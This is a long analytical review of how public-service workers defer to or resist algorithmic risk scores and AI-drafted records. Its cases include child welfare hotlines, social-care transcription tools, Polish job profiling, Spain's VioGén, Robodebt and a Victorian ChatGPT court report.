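The timing of the score is the most plausible reason for a real difference in how teams used it. In Larimer County, teams heard the allegation, looked at the score and then deliberated, so the score could influence the questions they asked. In Douglas County, teams saw the score when they had largely finished deliberating.

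Douglas County chose this order after trying both for four weeks. Vaithianathan and colleagues report a concern that teams shown a high score first would screen the report in without further thought. Larimer County's teams saw the score earlier and still screened out many high-scoring children, which suggests that this need not happen. However, neither trial randomized when teams saw the score, and the counties differed in other ways.

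Training seems a weaker explanation. Workers in Larimer County practised with examples in which following the score would be a mistake. Douglas County also gave its staff practice cases, as part of three hours of training, and warned them that the score did not reflect the current allegation. Some of the filmed caseworkers clearly remembered little about how the model worked, but there are no comparable recordings from Larimer County.

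Before the launch, Douglas County staff had also worked through old reports in mock meetings, and several said the scores had changed how they thought about a case. Feedback may explain the contrast with the filmed meetings. In the mock meetings, staff learned what had later happened to each family, so they could see when the score had reflected something they had missed. In live meetings, they had no such feedback when a score differed from their own judgment.

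Group discussion alone cannot explain the difference, because both counties used it. It may help explain why workers in neither county deferred strongly to the scores, since a worker who wants to follow a score has to persuade colleagues who have heard the same report, but neither trial included people working alone for comparison. Larimer County's larger teams reduced some disparities more, but the county did not assign team sizes at random.

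Chance could also account for some of the gap. Larimer County's main results were close to the threshold for statistical significance, and estimates that barely pass it tend to exaggerate the true effect. A repeat of the trial might well find a smaller benefit.

### A trial in which decisions moved towards the score

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual case records when deciding which cases needed closer attention. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others.

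Later reports of maltreatment also fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened. The fall in reports suggests that the extra attention helped, although moving a child into foster care may also make another report less likely. The Northampton supervisors were deciding where to direct scrutiny, which is close to the purpose of a risk score. The Colorado teams had to decide whether a particular allegation justified an investigation, and a prediction that ignored the allegation could inform only part of that decision.

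## Interviews and surveys of workers

A decision record can show that a worker followed a risk score, but not why. The worker may have found the score convincing, or may have thought it was wrong but followed it because a manager was counting overrides. The Allegheny records therefore could not distinguish automation bias from fear of blame. Interviews and observation give a better idea of workers' reasons, but the samples are too small to show how common each reason is.

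### How Allegheny workers read the score

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues report on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews at the county's hotline office. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two of the supervisors make 14 decisions. The county had been using the tool for about five years.

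Most workers said the score played a fairly minor part in their decisions. They paid more attention to the allegation itself, who was making it, and why. Parents in a custody dispute, for example, may report each other repeatedly, and every report can raise the family's score. In one case, the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode the high score. In another, they screened in a report with a low score because a relative who might pose a risk was visiting the child, and the tool had no information about the visit.

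These examples help to explain earlier results from the same hotline. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that workers departed from wrong scores, but could only guess that the workers were comparing the scores with information the model lacked.

The workers knew much more about the families than about the tool. The county had deliberately told them little about the model because it feared staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers therefore ran informal experiments. They bet on a family's score before revealing it, or ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Some of their conclusions were right, such as that a long series of earlier reports tends to raise the score. But several workers wrongly thought that more people in a report meant a higher score, when the model gave the number of children a negative weight.

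A worker who discounts a high score because the family has five children misunderstands the model, even if the override turns out to be right. But some of the confusion was not the workers' fault. One supervisor ran the tool again on the same report and saw the score fall from 14 to 7, although nothing in the report appeared to have changed.

Workers also objected that the score predicts how likely a child is to be removed within two years, when they wanted to know whether the child was safe now. One screener pointed out that the agency's own involvement makes removal more likely, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". Workers with these objections could ignore the score even if they thought it was accurate.

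### Close calls and hurried decisions

All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped them with some decisions, mostly when they were unsure. One supervisor described running the tool on "something iffy", seeing a high score and concluding that the report should definitely go to an investigator. One screener said they usually followed the recommendation more "if you're in a hurry". This directly supports the idea that time pressure increases deference, but it comes from one person.

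A worker can truthfully say that the score rarely matters even though it determines the outcome of many cases. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports a year and its staff are torn over 1,000 of them. If they use the score to decide only those, they will disregard it nine times out of ten, but it will still determine what happens to 1,000 families.

Using the score to decide a close case is reasonable if the score reflects something the worker doesn't know. But a wrong score can do the most harm in these cases, because the worker has no firm view to weigh against it. Mid-range scores were little help in close cases, and the Allegheny workers generally disregarded them, much as the teams in Douglas County did.

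### Pressure not to override

Several workers felt they should not disagree with the tool "too often". An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory screen-in flag. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but they believed they had exceeded it in some months. One supervisor described reviewing high-scoring reports with screeners who saw no safety concern in them, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some workers said they sometimes agreed with a score against their own judgement.

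Workers also had to write an explanation when they overrode the flag. The designers had intended this to make workers stop and think, but workers found it tedious. Some had used the explanation to question a score, but stopped sending comments after receiving a reply about why the score was right. The requirement therefore made disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it.

Screeners also faced pressure to screen reports out. The caseworkers who investigate reports sometimes complained about ones they thought the hotline should have screened out. One screener estimated that following every score would require at least 50% more of these caseworkers. A supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening them.

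A worker who follows a score against their own judgement is not showing automation bias. The interviews therefore make fear of blame a more likely explanation for the extra screen-ins that De-Arteaga and colleagues found among reports with a mistaken flag. This evidence is not conclusive, because workers may find it easier to tell a researcher about pressure from management than to admit that they did not check the score.

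### Thirteen practitioners and three tools

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services practitioners at four sites in Britain and the United States to look for deference to their tools. One British tool displayed warning flags according to fixed rules, another produced a two-page brief on each family, and the American tool gave a risk score. Each interview lasted about an hour and included three invented cases.

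Snow found that nine practitioners combined AI tools with their own judgement, five ignored the tools and one deferred to them. Two people fell into two groups, so these figures cover 13 practitioners. Snow found no link between practitioners' experience and how they used the tools.

The finding that deference was rare is weaker than it sounds. Five of the 13 participants were not yet using their tool, so they were predicting their own behaviour. The tools' designers had arranged the interviews and may have chosen people who used the tools thoughtfully. Snow counted practitioners as combining the tool with their judgement if they were willing to reconsider or change a decision because of it, but this could also describe someone who usually defers. One participant recalled being instructed not to base decisions solely on the tool, so some practitioners may have been giving the approved answer.

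The one practitioner who deferred to the tool had first said that neither five warning flags nor none "would be the thing that guides my decision". Snow then described a case in which the tool had marked a child as high risk, but the practitioner had met the child and had no worries. She said she would investigate at once, because five flags meant something was going on.

Snow suggests this may have been caution rather than automation bias. Investigating a flagged case is also a way of checking the flag, so it is a mild form of deference. It would be much clearer evidence of automation bias if a worker dropped a case because of a low score, against their own judgement, and Snow found no example of this.

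The invented cases also showed that combining a tool with human judgement does not remove human error. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance, but the office had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before. Several practitioners said the earlier mistake would make them more cautious. Snow treats this as bias from a vivid memory, though a recent failure could also be a sensible reason to check the case more carefully. Seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their own judgement showed some bias of this general kind.

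### Changing the inputs to get the right output

Workers can also control a tool's output by changing what they enter. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes this practice at a nonprofit child welfare agency in Wisconsin. Over a two-year study, Saxena observed 80 team meetings and then interviewed 20 staff.

The state required the agency to use an algorithm based on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment, or CANS. Caseworkers score a foster child on 104 items, drawing on what the foster parents tell them. The algorithm uses these scores to recommend mental health services and a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and to set how much the state pays the foster parents. Caseworkers repeat the assessment every six months.

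CANS covers the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. One consultant described a child who had a severe crisis every year around the holidays, when a foster parent had to stop working to provide full-time care. The assessment could not account for a crisis that everybody expected but that had not yet happened, so staff edited the scores in advance.

Money was another reason to change the scores. The payment falls when a child improves, so foster parents lose income for caring for the child well. Caseworkers sometimes exaggerated a child's needs to keep good foster parents from giving up the placement. Some foster parents also pressed for higher scores. A supervisor described parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and expected the same for the next. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise the payment without attracting attention.

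Staff also changed scores when the recommended placement was unavailable. If the algorithm recommended a residential centre and every centre was full, they adjusted the scores to fit a group home or foster home that had room, even if that home was poorly equipped for the child.

An agency log would record these cases as compliance because the placement matched the recommendation, even though the workers had decided first and then produced a recommendation to match. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence of deference if workers can change the inputs.

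The practice can also mislead other people. Saxena and Guha report that the scores no longer reflected children's true needs and that some children went to services they did not need. A colleague who takes over a case and trusts its scores will repeat an error that began when another worker tried to get around the tool.

This resistance persisted despite heavy workloads, even though it added to them. Case managers handled about 20 cases each, and most left within two years. Like the workers in Lipsky's theory, they kept their own purpose, in this case keeping a child in a stable home. But only two of the 20 people interviewed were case managers. Saxena and Guha deliberately chose more experienced staff, so the study shows less about newcomers, who may be more likely to accept a recommendation.

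Staff preferred a second tool, which the agency had designed itself. It helped teams discuss a child's trauma and relationships under seven headings and track changes over time. Saxena and Guha warn that any decision tool can become a "safe default" for people with high workloads, and they credit the agency's regular meetings with giving staff enough time to use this one properly. The evidence comes from staff accounts and has no comparison group, but it is consistent with the idea that the time available affects how people use a tool.

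### How errors enter an AI-drafted record

A worker who disagrees with a risk score has to act on that disagreement. When a tool drafts a record, the worker accepts every sentence they don't change, so relying on the tool means signing text they haven't fully checked.

An AI transcription tool first uses speech-recognition software to turn a recording into a transcript. A language model then summarises the transcript or uses it to fill in a standard form. The social worker edits the result and copies it into the case system.

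The University of York's *Automatic transcripts* describes speech recognition as a combination of two models, one of the sounds of a language and one of how those sounds form words and phrases. The second model helps the software choose between similar sounds, but it also makes mistakes look like ordinary language. If a grandmother says that a boy "hasn't been eating" and the software produces "has been eating", the sentence still reads naturally.

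Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that AI transcription tools can perform worse for people with some accents, people with speech impediments and people whose first language is not English. Bruff was speaking in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. NYU warns in a user guide that transcription software can also add words that nobody spoke.

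The language model may then introduce errors of its own, even if the transcript is perfect.

| Stage | What can go wrong | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | A wrong name, a lost "not", or words that nobody said | Compare the transcript with the recording |
| Summary | An invented detail, a missing concern or a change of emphasis | Compare the summary with the transcript |
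| Review | The worker skims past an error or removes something true | Ask a second person to check against the recording |

Bruff described a draft that mentioned signs of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had discussed in the meeting. The error could have arisen in the speech recognition or in the writing of the draft. If it arose in the speech recognition, the transcript would contain it too, so a worker could not catch it by comparing the draft with the transcript. The worker would have to remember the meeting or check the recording.

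According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. The difference showed in the use of words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex". A social worker who reads that a woman "manages at home" may not notice any bias, because seeing it requires a comparison with how the model describes a man with the same difficulties.

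### What British social workers said about the drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its study, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice body for adult social care, the study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, with interviews from spring to autumn 2025. Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools. The researchers also spoke to council managers and to experts on developing and testing the software.

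Most social workers said the tools saved time. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several described large improvements in their lives, such as working normal hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. One used the time she saved to keep in touch with children about ordinary things, such as their day at school.

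Even enthusiastic users had found errors, such as names that were misspelt or belonged to the wrong person. One draft dwelt on trivial matters such as the weather or a pet when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing the child. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Accounts differ on whether the most alarming error, false warnings of suicidal thoughts, has reached official records. The Christian charity CARE says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it has. In the case Bruff described, the social worker noticed the invented symptoms and removed them before the record reached the council's system. That case is good evidence that the tools can produce serious errors, but it is also an example of a successful check.

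The study cannot show how often such errors occur. Bruff said this was hard to establish because councils' evaluations tend to focus on efficiency rather than the quality of records. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

### Time saved and time spent checking

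Some social workers spent about two minutes checking a draft for glaring errors before pasting it into the case system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. The institute found little agreement about what a proper check should involve.

This makes time savings hard to interpret. Suppose two social workers each have ten meetings to write up, and each write-up would take 40 minutes by hand. If the first spends two minutes checking each AI draft, she saves 380 minutes in total. If the second spends 35 minutes on each, she saves only 50. The first worker will report more favorably on the tool, and will probably leave more of its mistakes in the records. Some of the difference in savings must come from the work itself, since a routine visit needs less checking than a child protection meeting. But if an evaluation measured only minutes saved, careless checking would look like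 a benefit.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said in the same webinar that before adopting a transcription tool, the council found that its frontline children's staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week. He said a trial in an adult protection team saved up to nine hours a week on administration. The council has since trained 1,100 staff, about 300 of whom use the tool regularly. It has not used the time saved to give social workers more cases, but Morgan said that some other areas had, as Lipsky's theory would predict.

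Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every note and take responsibility for it. Its managers also check that records are personal to each family and do not look as if AI wrote them. This should discourage people from pasting in a draft unread, but the managers' check may miss an invented sentence if it is written in a personal style. Removing the signs of AI also makes it harder for a later reader, such as a judge, to know which records need extra care. Bruff said the institute wanted decision-makers to be able to identify the use of AI more easily.

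The public may imagine a more thorough check than a two-minute skim. Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, told the CELCIS webinar about an experiment in which English carers read about an assessment of someone's care needs. They broadly supported the process when the description mentioned a social worker checking the AI summary, but had a much lower opinion of it when no check was mentioned.

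### Responsibility without clear instructions

Councils and software companies told the institute that social workers were responsible for correcting the drafts. Social workers accepted this as part of their professional duty. Bruff questioned whether they should answer for every failure of a model that a large technology company had built, and said it was unclear who would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care.

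The wide range of habits and the earlier experiment with pilots both suggest that responsibility alone does not reliably make people check carefully. A social worker who believes a two-minute check is enough will not feel that they are taking a risk.

*Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the British Association of Social Workers' article on the study, reported a worry that the tools took away social workers' professional judgement and voice. One worker said the tool would not suit their casual way of talking, in which important details come up here and there. Others said they lacked the training to benefit from it.

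An AI draft can also fill in what a person left out. For *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI transcription tool to four social workers in South Korea who cared for older people at home. After two weeks, the workers said the tool had shown them information they had missed in client interviews. This is very little evidence, but handwritten notes also have gaps, and the British interviews did not measure how many errors social workers made before they had the tools.

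Social Work England, the profession's regulator, has also commissioned research, *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, which covers education as well as practice.

### What American social workers reported

Borah and colleagues worked with the National Association of Social Workers to survey American social workers, and asked users to rate each kind of AI tool. About 71% of those who rated AI for clinical documentation called it very or extremely useful, compared with 39% of those who rated it for predicting risk. Only 49 people rated the risk tools, so the 39% figure is much less certain.

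When naming challenges, about 41% of respondents cited ethical concerns about using AI for decisions, and 27% cited a lack of training or understanding. Some wrote that social workers might come to depend on AI. Users who described looking up information with AI consistently said it was important to verify the results.

Only 17 people, or 1.4%, named incorrect or unreliable output as a challenge. Errors may be more common than this figure suggests, because the survey may not have listed them as an answer option and people can report only the errors they have noticed.

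Almost 45% of respondents used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, while about 12% used AI products made for human services. If a social worker drafts a letter with a general chatbot outside the agency's systems, the agency may have no copy of the draft or way to know what the worker changed. Asking the worker may then be the only way to learn that AI was involved.

The survey was voluntary and may have attracted people with strong opinions about AI. Borah and colleagues distributed it through the professional association and the federal departments for veterans and defence, so it may overrepresent social workers in those services. It also relied on self-reports, so respondents who believe in verifying AI output could still have filed drafts they hadn't read.

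### Why workers may not notice their own deference

One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never led them to change a recommendation. As the researchers watched, the same screener decided to screen out a report, then saw a high score and recommended screening it in. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory flag.

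The screener may have misunderstood the rule or felt pressure from managers, so this was not necessarily automation bias, but it shows that a sincere denial can be wrong. Only seven of the observed recommendations used the tool, so one change is weak evidence of how often this happens.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's British interviews show a similar gap. The workers felt confident of catching AI errors, so none reported any getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Those who agreed to an interview may have been more careful than their colleagues. People also notice other people's mistakes more easily than their own, particularly when they are reading a record for the first time and need to use it.

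Workers can also overestimate how often they catch errors because they don't remember the ones they missed. Suppose a social worker receives 100 drafts that each contain one serious error and corrects 70 of them. The worker can remember the 70 corrections but not the 30 failures, because those drafts seemed accurate. Asked how often they catch errors, the worker could honestly answer "always". The same applies when a risk tool omits something and the worker doesn't think of it either, because the worker has no memory of missing it.

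Workers also have reasons to play down the deference they do notice. Social workers regard judgement as central to their profession, and many employers tell them not to rely on a tool alone. Self-reports are therefore likely to understate deference, but someone who dislikes a tool, or who has made a bad decision, may exaggerate the pressure to follow the tool.

Researchers can reduce the problem by watching people work or by asking what they would do in a particular case. Kawakami and colleagues and Snow found their contradictions this way. Changes over several years are harder to study with these methods. The Allegheny workers believed that they disagreed with the tool less often than before, because they had become used to it and no longer expected anyone to act on their objections. Testing that belief would require yearly counts of overrides.

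## Override counts and public inquiries

The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether staff think for themselves, though an agency can cite its overrides as evidence that they do, and a critic can cite how few there are as evidence that they don't. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff override 50. The count would be the same whether staff had caught half the errors or rejected 50 correct recommendations.

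| | All 50 overrides correct a wrong recommendation | Only five do |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 45 |
| Mistakes in the final decisions | 50 | 140 |

The override rate is the same, but in one office staff have halved the number of mistakes and in the other they have added 40. (The table assumes that rejecting a right recommendation always leads to a wrong decision.)

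If the override rate is lower than the error rate, it does limit how many errors the staff can have caught:

**largest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ error rate**

If staff override 5% of recommendations and 10% are wrong, they catch at most half the errors. If only 2% are wrong, they could be catching all of them. A low override rate is therefore worrying when there is separate evidence that the system is often wrong. To get that evidence, somebody has to re-examine a sample of cases, including those in which staff accepted the recommendation.

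### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

Polish job centres used an automated system from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help unemployed people could get. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system gave every entry a score from 0 to 8. The final calculation put the person in one of three profiles. HIIG, a German internet research institute, says the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

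Staff could change a profile, but the rules made this difficult. Polish digital rights campaigners reported that staff did so in fewer than one case in 100, because they lacked time, feared their supervisors and believed the system was objective. If at least 10% of the profiles were wrong, staff corrected at most a tenth of the errors this way.

Many profiles were probably wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analysis. These faults are serious, but they do not show how many people were wrongly profiled.

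Staff who left the profiles unchanged did not necessarily trust them. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. This makes it less likely that all staff deferred mainly because they trusted the system's results over their own judgment. An employee who finds a profile useless may still leave it in place if changing it is slow or risky.

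*How Context Matters*, a study of how Polish job-centre staff oversaw the system, argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which people work. It identifies four types of contextual factor, including policy. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will* similarly argues that an institution can make it harder to depart from automated recommendations, as the Allegheny hotline did by asking for written reasons.

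The override count may also miss some disagreement. Staff chose which of the fixed answers to enter and could influence a profile before it was produced, as the Wisconsin caseworkers did with children's scores.

Clients had few ways to correct profiles that staff had accepted. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the authorities kept the system's rules secret, and its introduction removed the right of appeal. AlgorithmWatch reports that many people nevertheless complained under administrative law. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the government later abolished profiling. The case did not establish how often the profiles were wrong.

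### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks the woman questions and enters her answers, and the software produces a risk level that ranges up to extreme. The level affects how the police protect her, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

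Spanish police officers keep the automatic result from VioGén, an algorithm that forecasts gender violence, about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure a decade later, for an article that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The rate may have stayed the same for ten years, or people may still be repeating the old figure.

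Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of an outside audit, concludes from the 95% agreement rate that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. This doesn't follow, because an officer who has just interviewed the woman may have reached the same view as the software, particularly since the software works from answers the officer entered.

According to AlgorithmWatch, officers can raise the level by hand if they see a higher risk. Raising a level can correct an underestimate, the more dangerous error for the woman, but not an overestimate. It would be useful to compare the 5% of levels that officers changed with the share that were too low, but nobody has established that share.

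The women's later outcomes give some idea of that share. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those rated at "low" risk reported further harm. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The New York Times found a judicial review of 98 of those killings, in which 55 of the women had a negligible or low score.

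These figures are good evidence that a low score does not mean a woman is safe, but weaker evidence that the scores are uninformative. If 90% of all women assessed had a negligible or low score, that group would account for 56% of the 98 killings and the other 10% would account for 44%. A woman with a higher score would then be about seven times as likely to be killed, even though most of the victims had low scores. The 90% is invented, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller. Police protection may also have prevented some killings among women with high scores, which would make the scores look less accurate than they were.

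The killings also do not show whether the officers deferred to the software, because an officer working without it might have rated some of the same women as low risk. To find automation bias, an inquiry would need cases where an officer had evidence of serious danger, such as a recent threat, and still kept the software's low score.

Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit since 2018, but no audit followed, so it reverse-engineered the system from outside and interviewed women. It reports that only 35% of women knew their risk score. A woman who doesn't know that her score is low cannot tell the officer what it leaves out. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness.

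### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. A risk model helped choose which applications officials examined by hand. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways. Amnesty International later reported that when officials reviewed a high-scoring application, they did not learn why the model had selected it.

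So a person did review these cases. But in December 2020 a parliamentary committee put much of the blame on how politicians, the tax authority and the courts had made and applied the rules. Parents could lose the whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs. Officials also treated groups of parents as suspects because those parents had used the same childcare agency.

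An official who demands full repayment over a missing receipt is applying a harsh rule, whatever they think of the score. Suppose two families each lack proof of a €200 payment, and the model selects only one of them. The official who opens that family's file will find a real gap in the paperwork, so the selection will look justified. This is unfair because nobody opened the other family's file, and the official can't discover that by reading the first file more carefully.

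Some officials may also have shown automation bias by reading a file more suspiciously because the model had selected it. The official findings are much stronger evidence of discrimination and harsh policy than of automation bias. The scandal may explain why Dutch civil servants were wary of an algorithm's scores in the experiment on choosing teachers.

### Robodebt and the removal of human review

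For much of the process in Australia's Robodebt scheme, no official was in a position to trust or distrust the computer's output, although the scheme is often treated as a warning about trusting computers. It looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings, by comparing what they had told the benefits agency with their employers' annual returns to the tax office.

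Meers, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that the agency had made such comparisons for years. They worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government. At the agency, a compliance officer would investigate each discrepancy, ask the person for payslips and, if necessary, write to the employer. Staff could do this for only about 20,000 cases a year. The online system that began in July 2016 eventually sent about 20,000 letters a week.

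It achieved this by making the recipient do the officer's work. People had to find evidence of their pay from as long as six years earlier. If they didn't, the system spread their annual earnings evenly over the period:

**assumed income per fortnight = total earnings ÷ number of fortnights**

For example, a woman might have earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and received benefits for the other half, when she had no work. The system averaged her A$13,000 total over the whole year, which came to A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. She could then appear to have hidden income while she was on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly. By law, her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

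By 27 January 2017, the agency had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. These figures come from the royal commission into the scheme, whose overview appears in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The commission said the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" at the agency. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them.

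This is not automation bias, which requires a person who could have checked the output. An override count for the online phase would have been close to zero because the agency had designed the process to exclude overrides.

Putting a person back in the process did not solve the problem either. The agency had run a manual version from July 2015, in which staff handled cases themselves but still used averaging much more widely than before. In 2017, after public criticism, the minister required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The scheme continued for more than two years after that. A reviewer who checked the calculation would have found the arithmetic correct, but the error was in the policy of treating an average as proof of a debt, which the reviewer had no authority to change.

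Some staff did see the error. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the process could not collect the information needed to work out a debt properly. She told her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, and then more senior managers. In January 2017, she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. It recommended proper consultation with frontline staff on new programmes, and better ways for managers to hear and respond to their feedback.

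Other staff could not intervene even in a single case. A Senate committee heard about a woman with a brain injury who kept receiving calls demanding repayment, although the agency should have paused recovery while a tribunal reviewed her debt. *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces evidence that staff eventually told her advocate that a computer was making the calls and that "they can't be overridden". The staff knew the calls were wrong, so they were not deferring to the computer.

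### A reviewer whom officials misled

The Ombudsman's office was also supposed to provide a human check. Its 2017 investigation found problems with fairness and transparency, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the agency had. Two years later, the government's chief legal adviser concluded that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government then stopped relying on averaging alone, cancelled the debts based on it and repaid the money.

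A 2026 finding suggests that the Ombudsman made its mistake because it was misled, rather than because it deferred to a system. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017, and that Mark Withnell had done so by misleading officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence.

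The royal commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman a false account of how legal advice from 2014, which warned against averaging, related to the final scheme. Relying on a false explanation from officials is not automation bias, so training staff to be more sceptical of algorithms would have done little to prevent it.

### The ChatGPT report in Victoria

The clearest official account of a worker passing on an AI tool's error comes from the Australian state of Victoria. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, concerns a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. Such reports help the court decide whether a child needs protection and where the child should live.

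The report said the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll as one of the parents' strengths because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". Other passages praised the parents' care and called the sexual behaviour "alleged misconduct". The department told OVIC that these passages made the danger to the child seem less serious and could have led child protection to do too little.

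The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but said they had checked and edited its text to make sure it made sense. Their team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week after the report went to the court, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed its unusual language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

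This is strong evidence of a commission error. The information about the doll was in the same report, so the worker could have seen the contradiction without consulting another file or knowing anything about language models. The worker either was untruthful about checking the text or read it without taking it in.

The manager's part is harder to classify because, although the worker's use of ChatGPT was well known in the team, OVIC does not establish that the manager knew it had helped to write this report. If the manager skimmed the report because a colleague wrote it, that was trust in the colleague rather than in the AI. The department also had wider concerns about how thoroughly this team assessed risk, so some of the team's reports might have been poor without any AI.

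The department reviewed 796 of the team's cases from a one-year period and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT in documents such as case notes and risk assessments. These signs included American spelling, nonsensical references and what the reviewers called "utopian" language. None of the other cases had the same potential to distort the assessment of risk. The count is uncertain because reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from bad practice. They would also have missed text that a worker had edited well or that never sounded odd. Newer models may leave fewer of the clues that alerted the lawyer.

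Managers knew almost nothing about how staff were using ChatGPT. Between July and December 2023, nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website. The department emailed them to ask how they had used it, and ten replied. Internet logs recorded who had visited the site but not what they had typed, so the department could not have counted how often staff accepted or changed ChatGPT's text.

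OVIC decided that guidance alone could not control the risk in child protection. It ordered the department to tell child-protection staff by 24 September 2024 not to use such tools for their work. From 5 November 2024, the department had to block ChatGPT and a list of similar services, prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot and look regularly for new tools to block. These controls had to stay in place until 5 November 2026, and the department had to send OVIC four progress reports during that period.

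Much of the order concerned privacy as well as accuracy. OVIC found it likely that the worker had entered names and other details about the family, though the worker denied doing so. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (June 2026) still cited the case in a warning to agencies about putting personal information into public tools. A ban can prevent such disclosures and removes one source of false text, but it does not show whether staff would check an approved tool's drafts more carefully.

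### Cases that became public because they went wrong

Public inquiries investigate errors that got through, not errors that staff corrected, so even a thorough inquiry cannot show how common automation bias is. Suppose 200 AI-drafted reports contain a serious error. Staff might correct 190 of them (95%) or only 20 (10%). In either case, an inquiry into one of the remaining errors would probably find a worker who missed it and a manager who signed the report.

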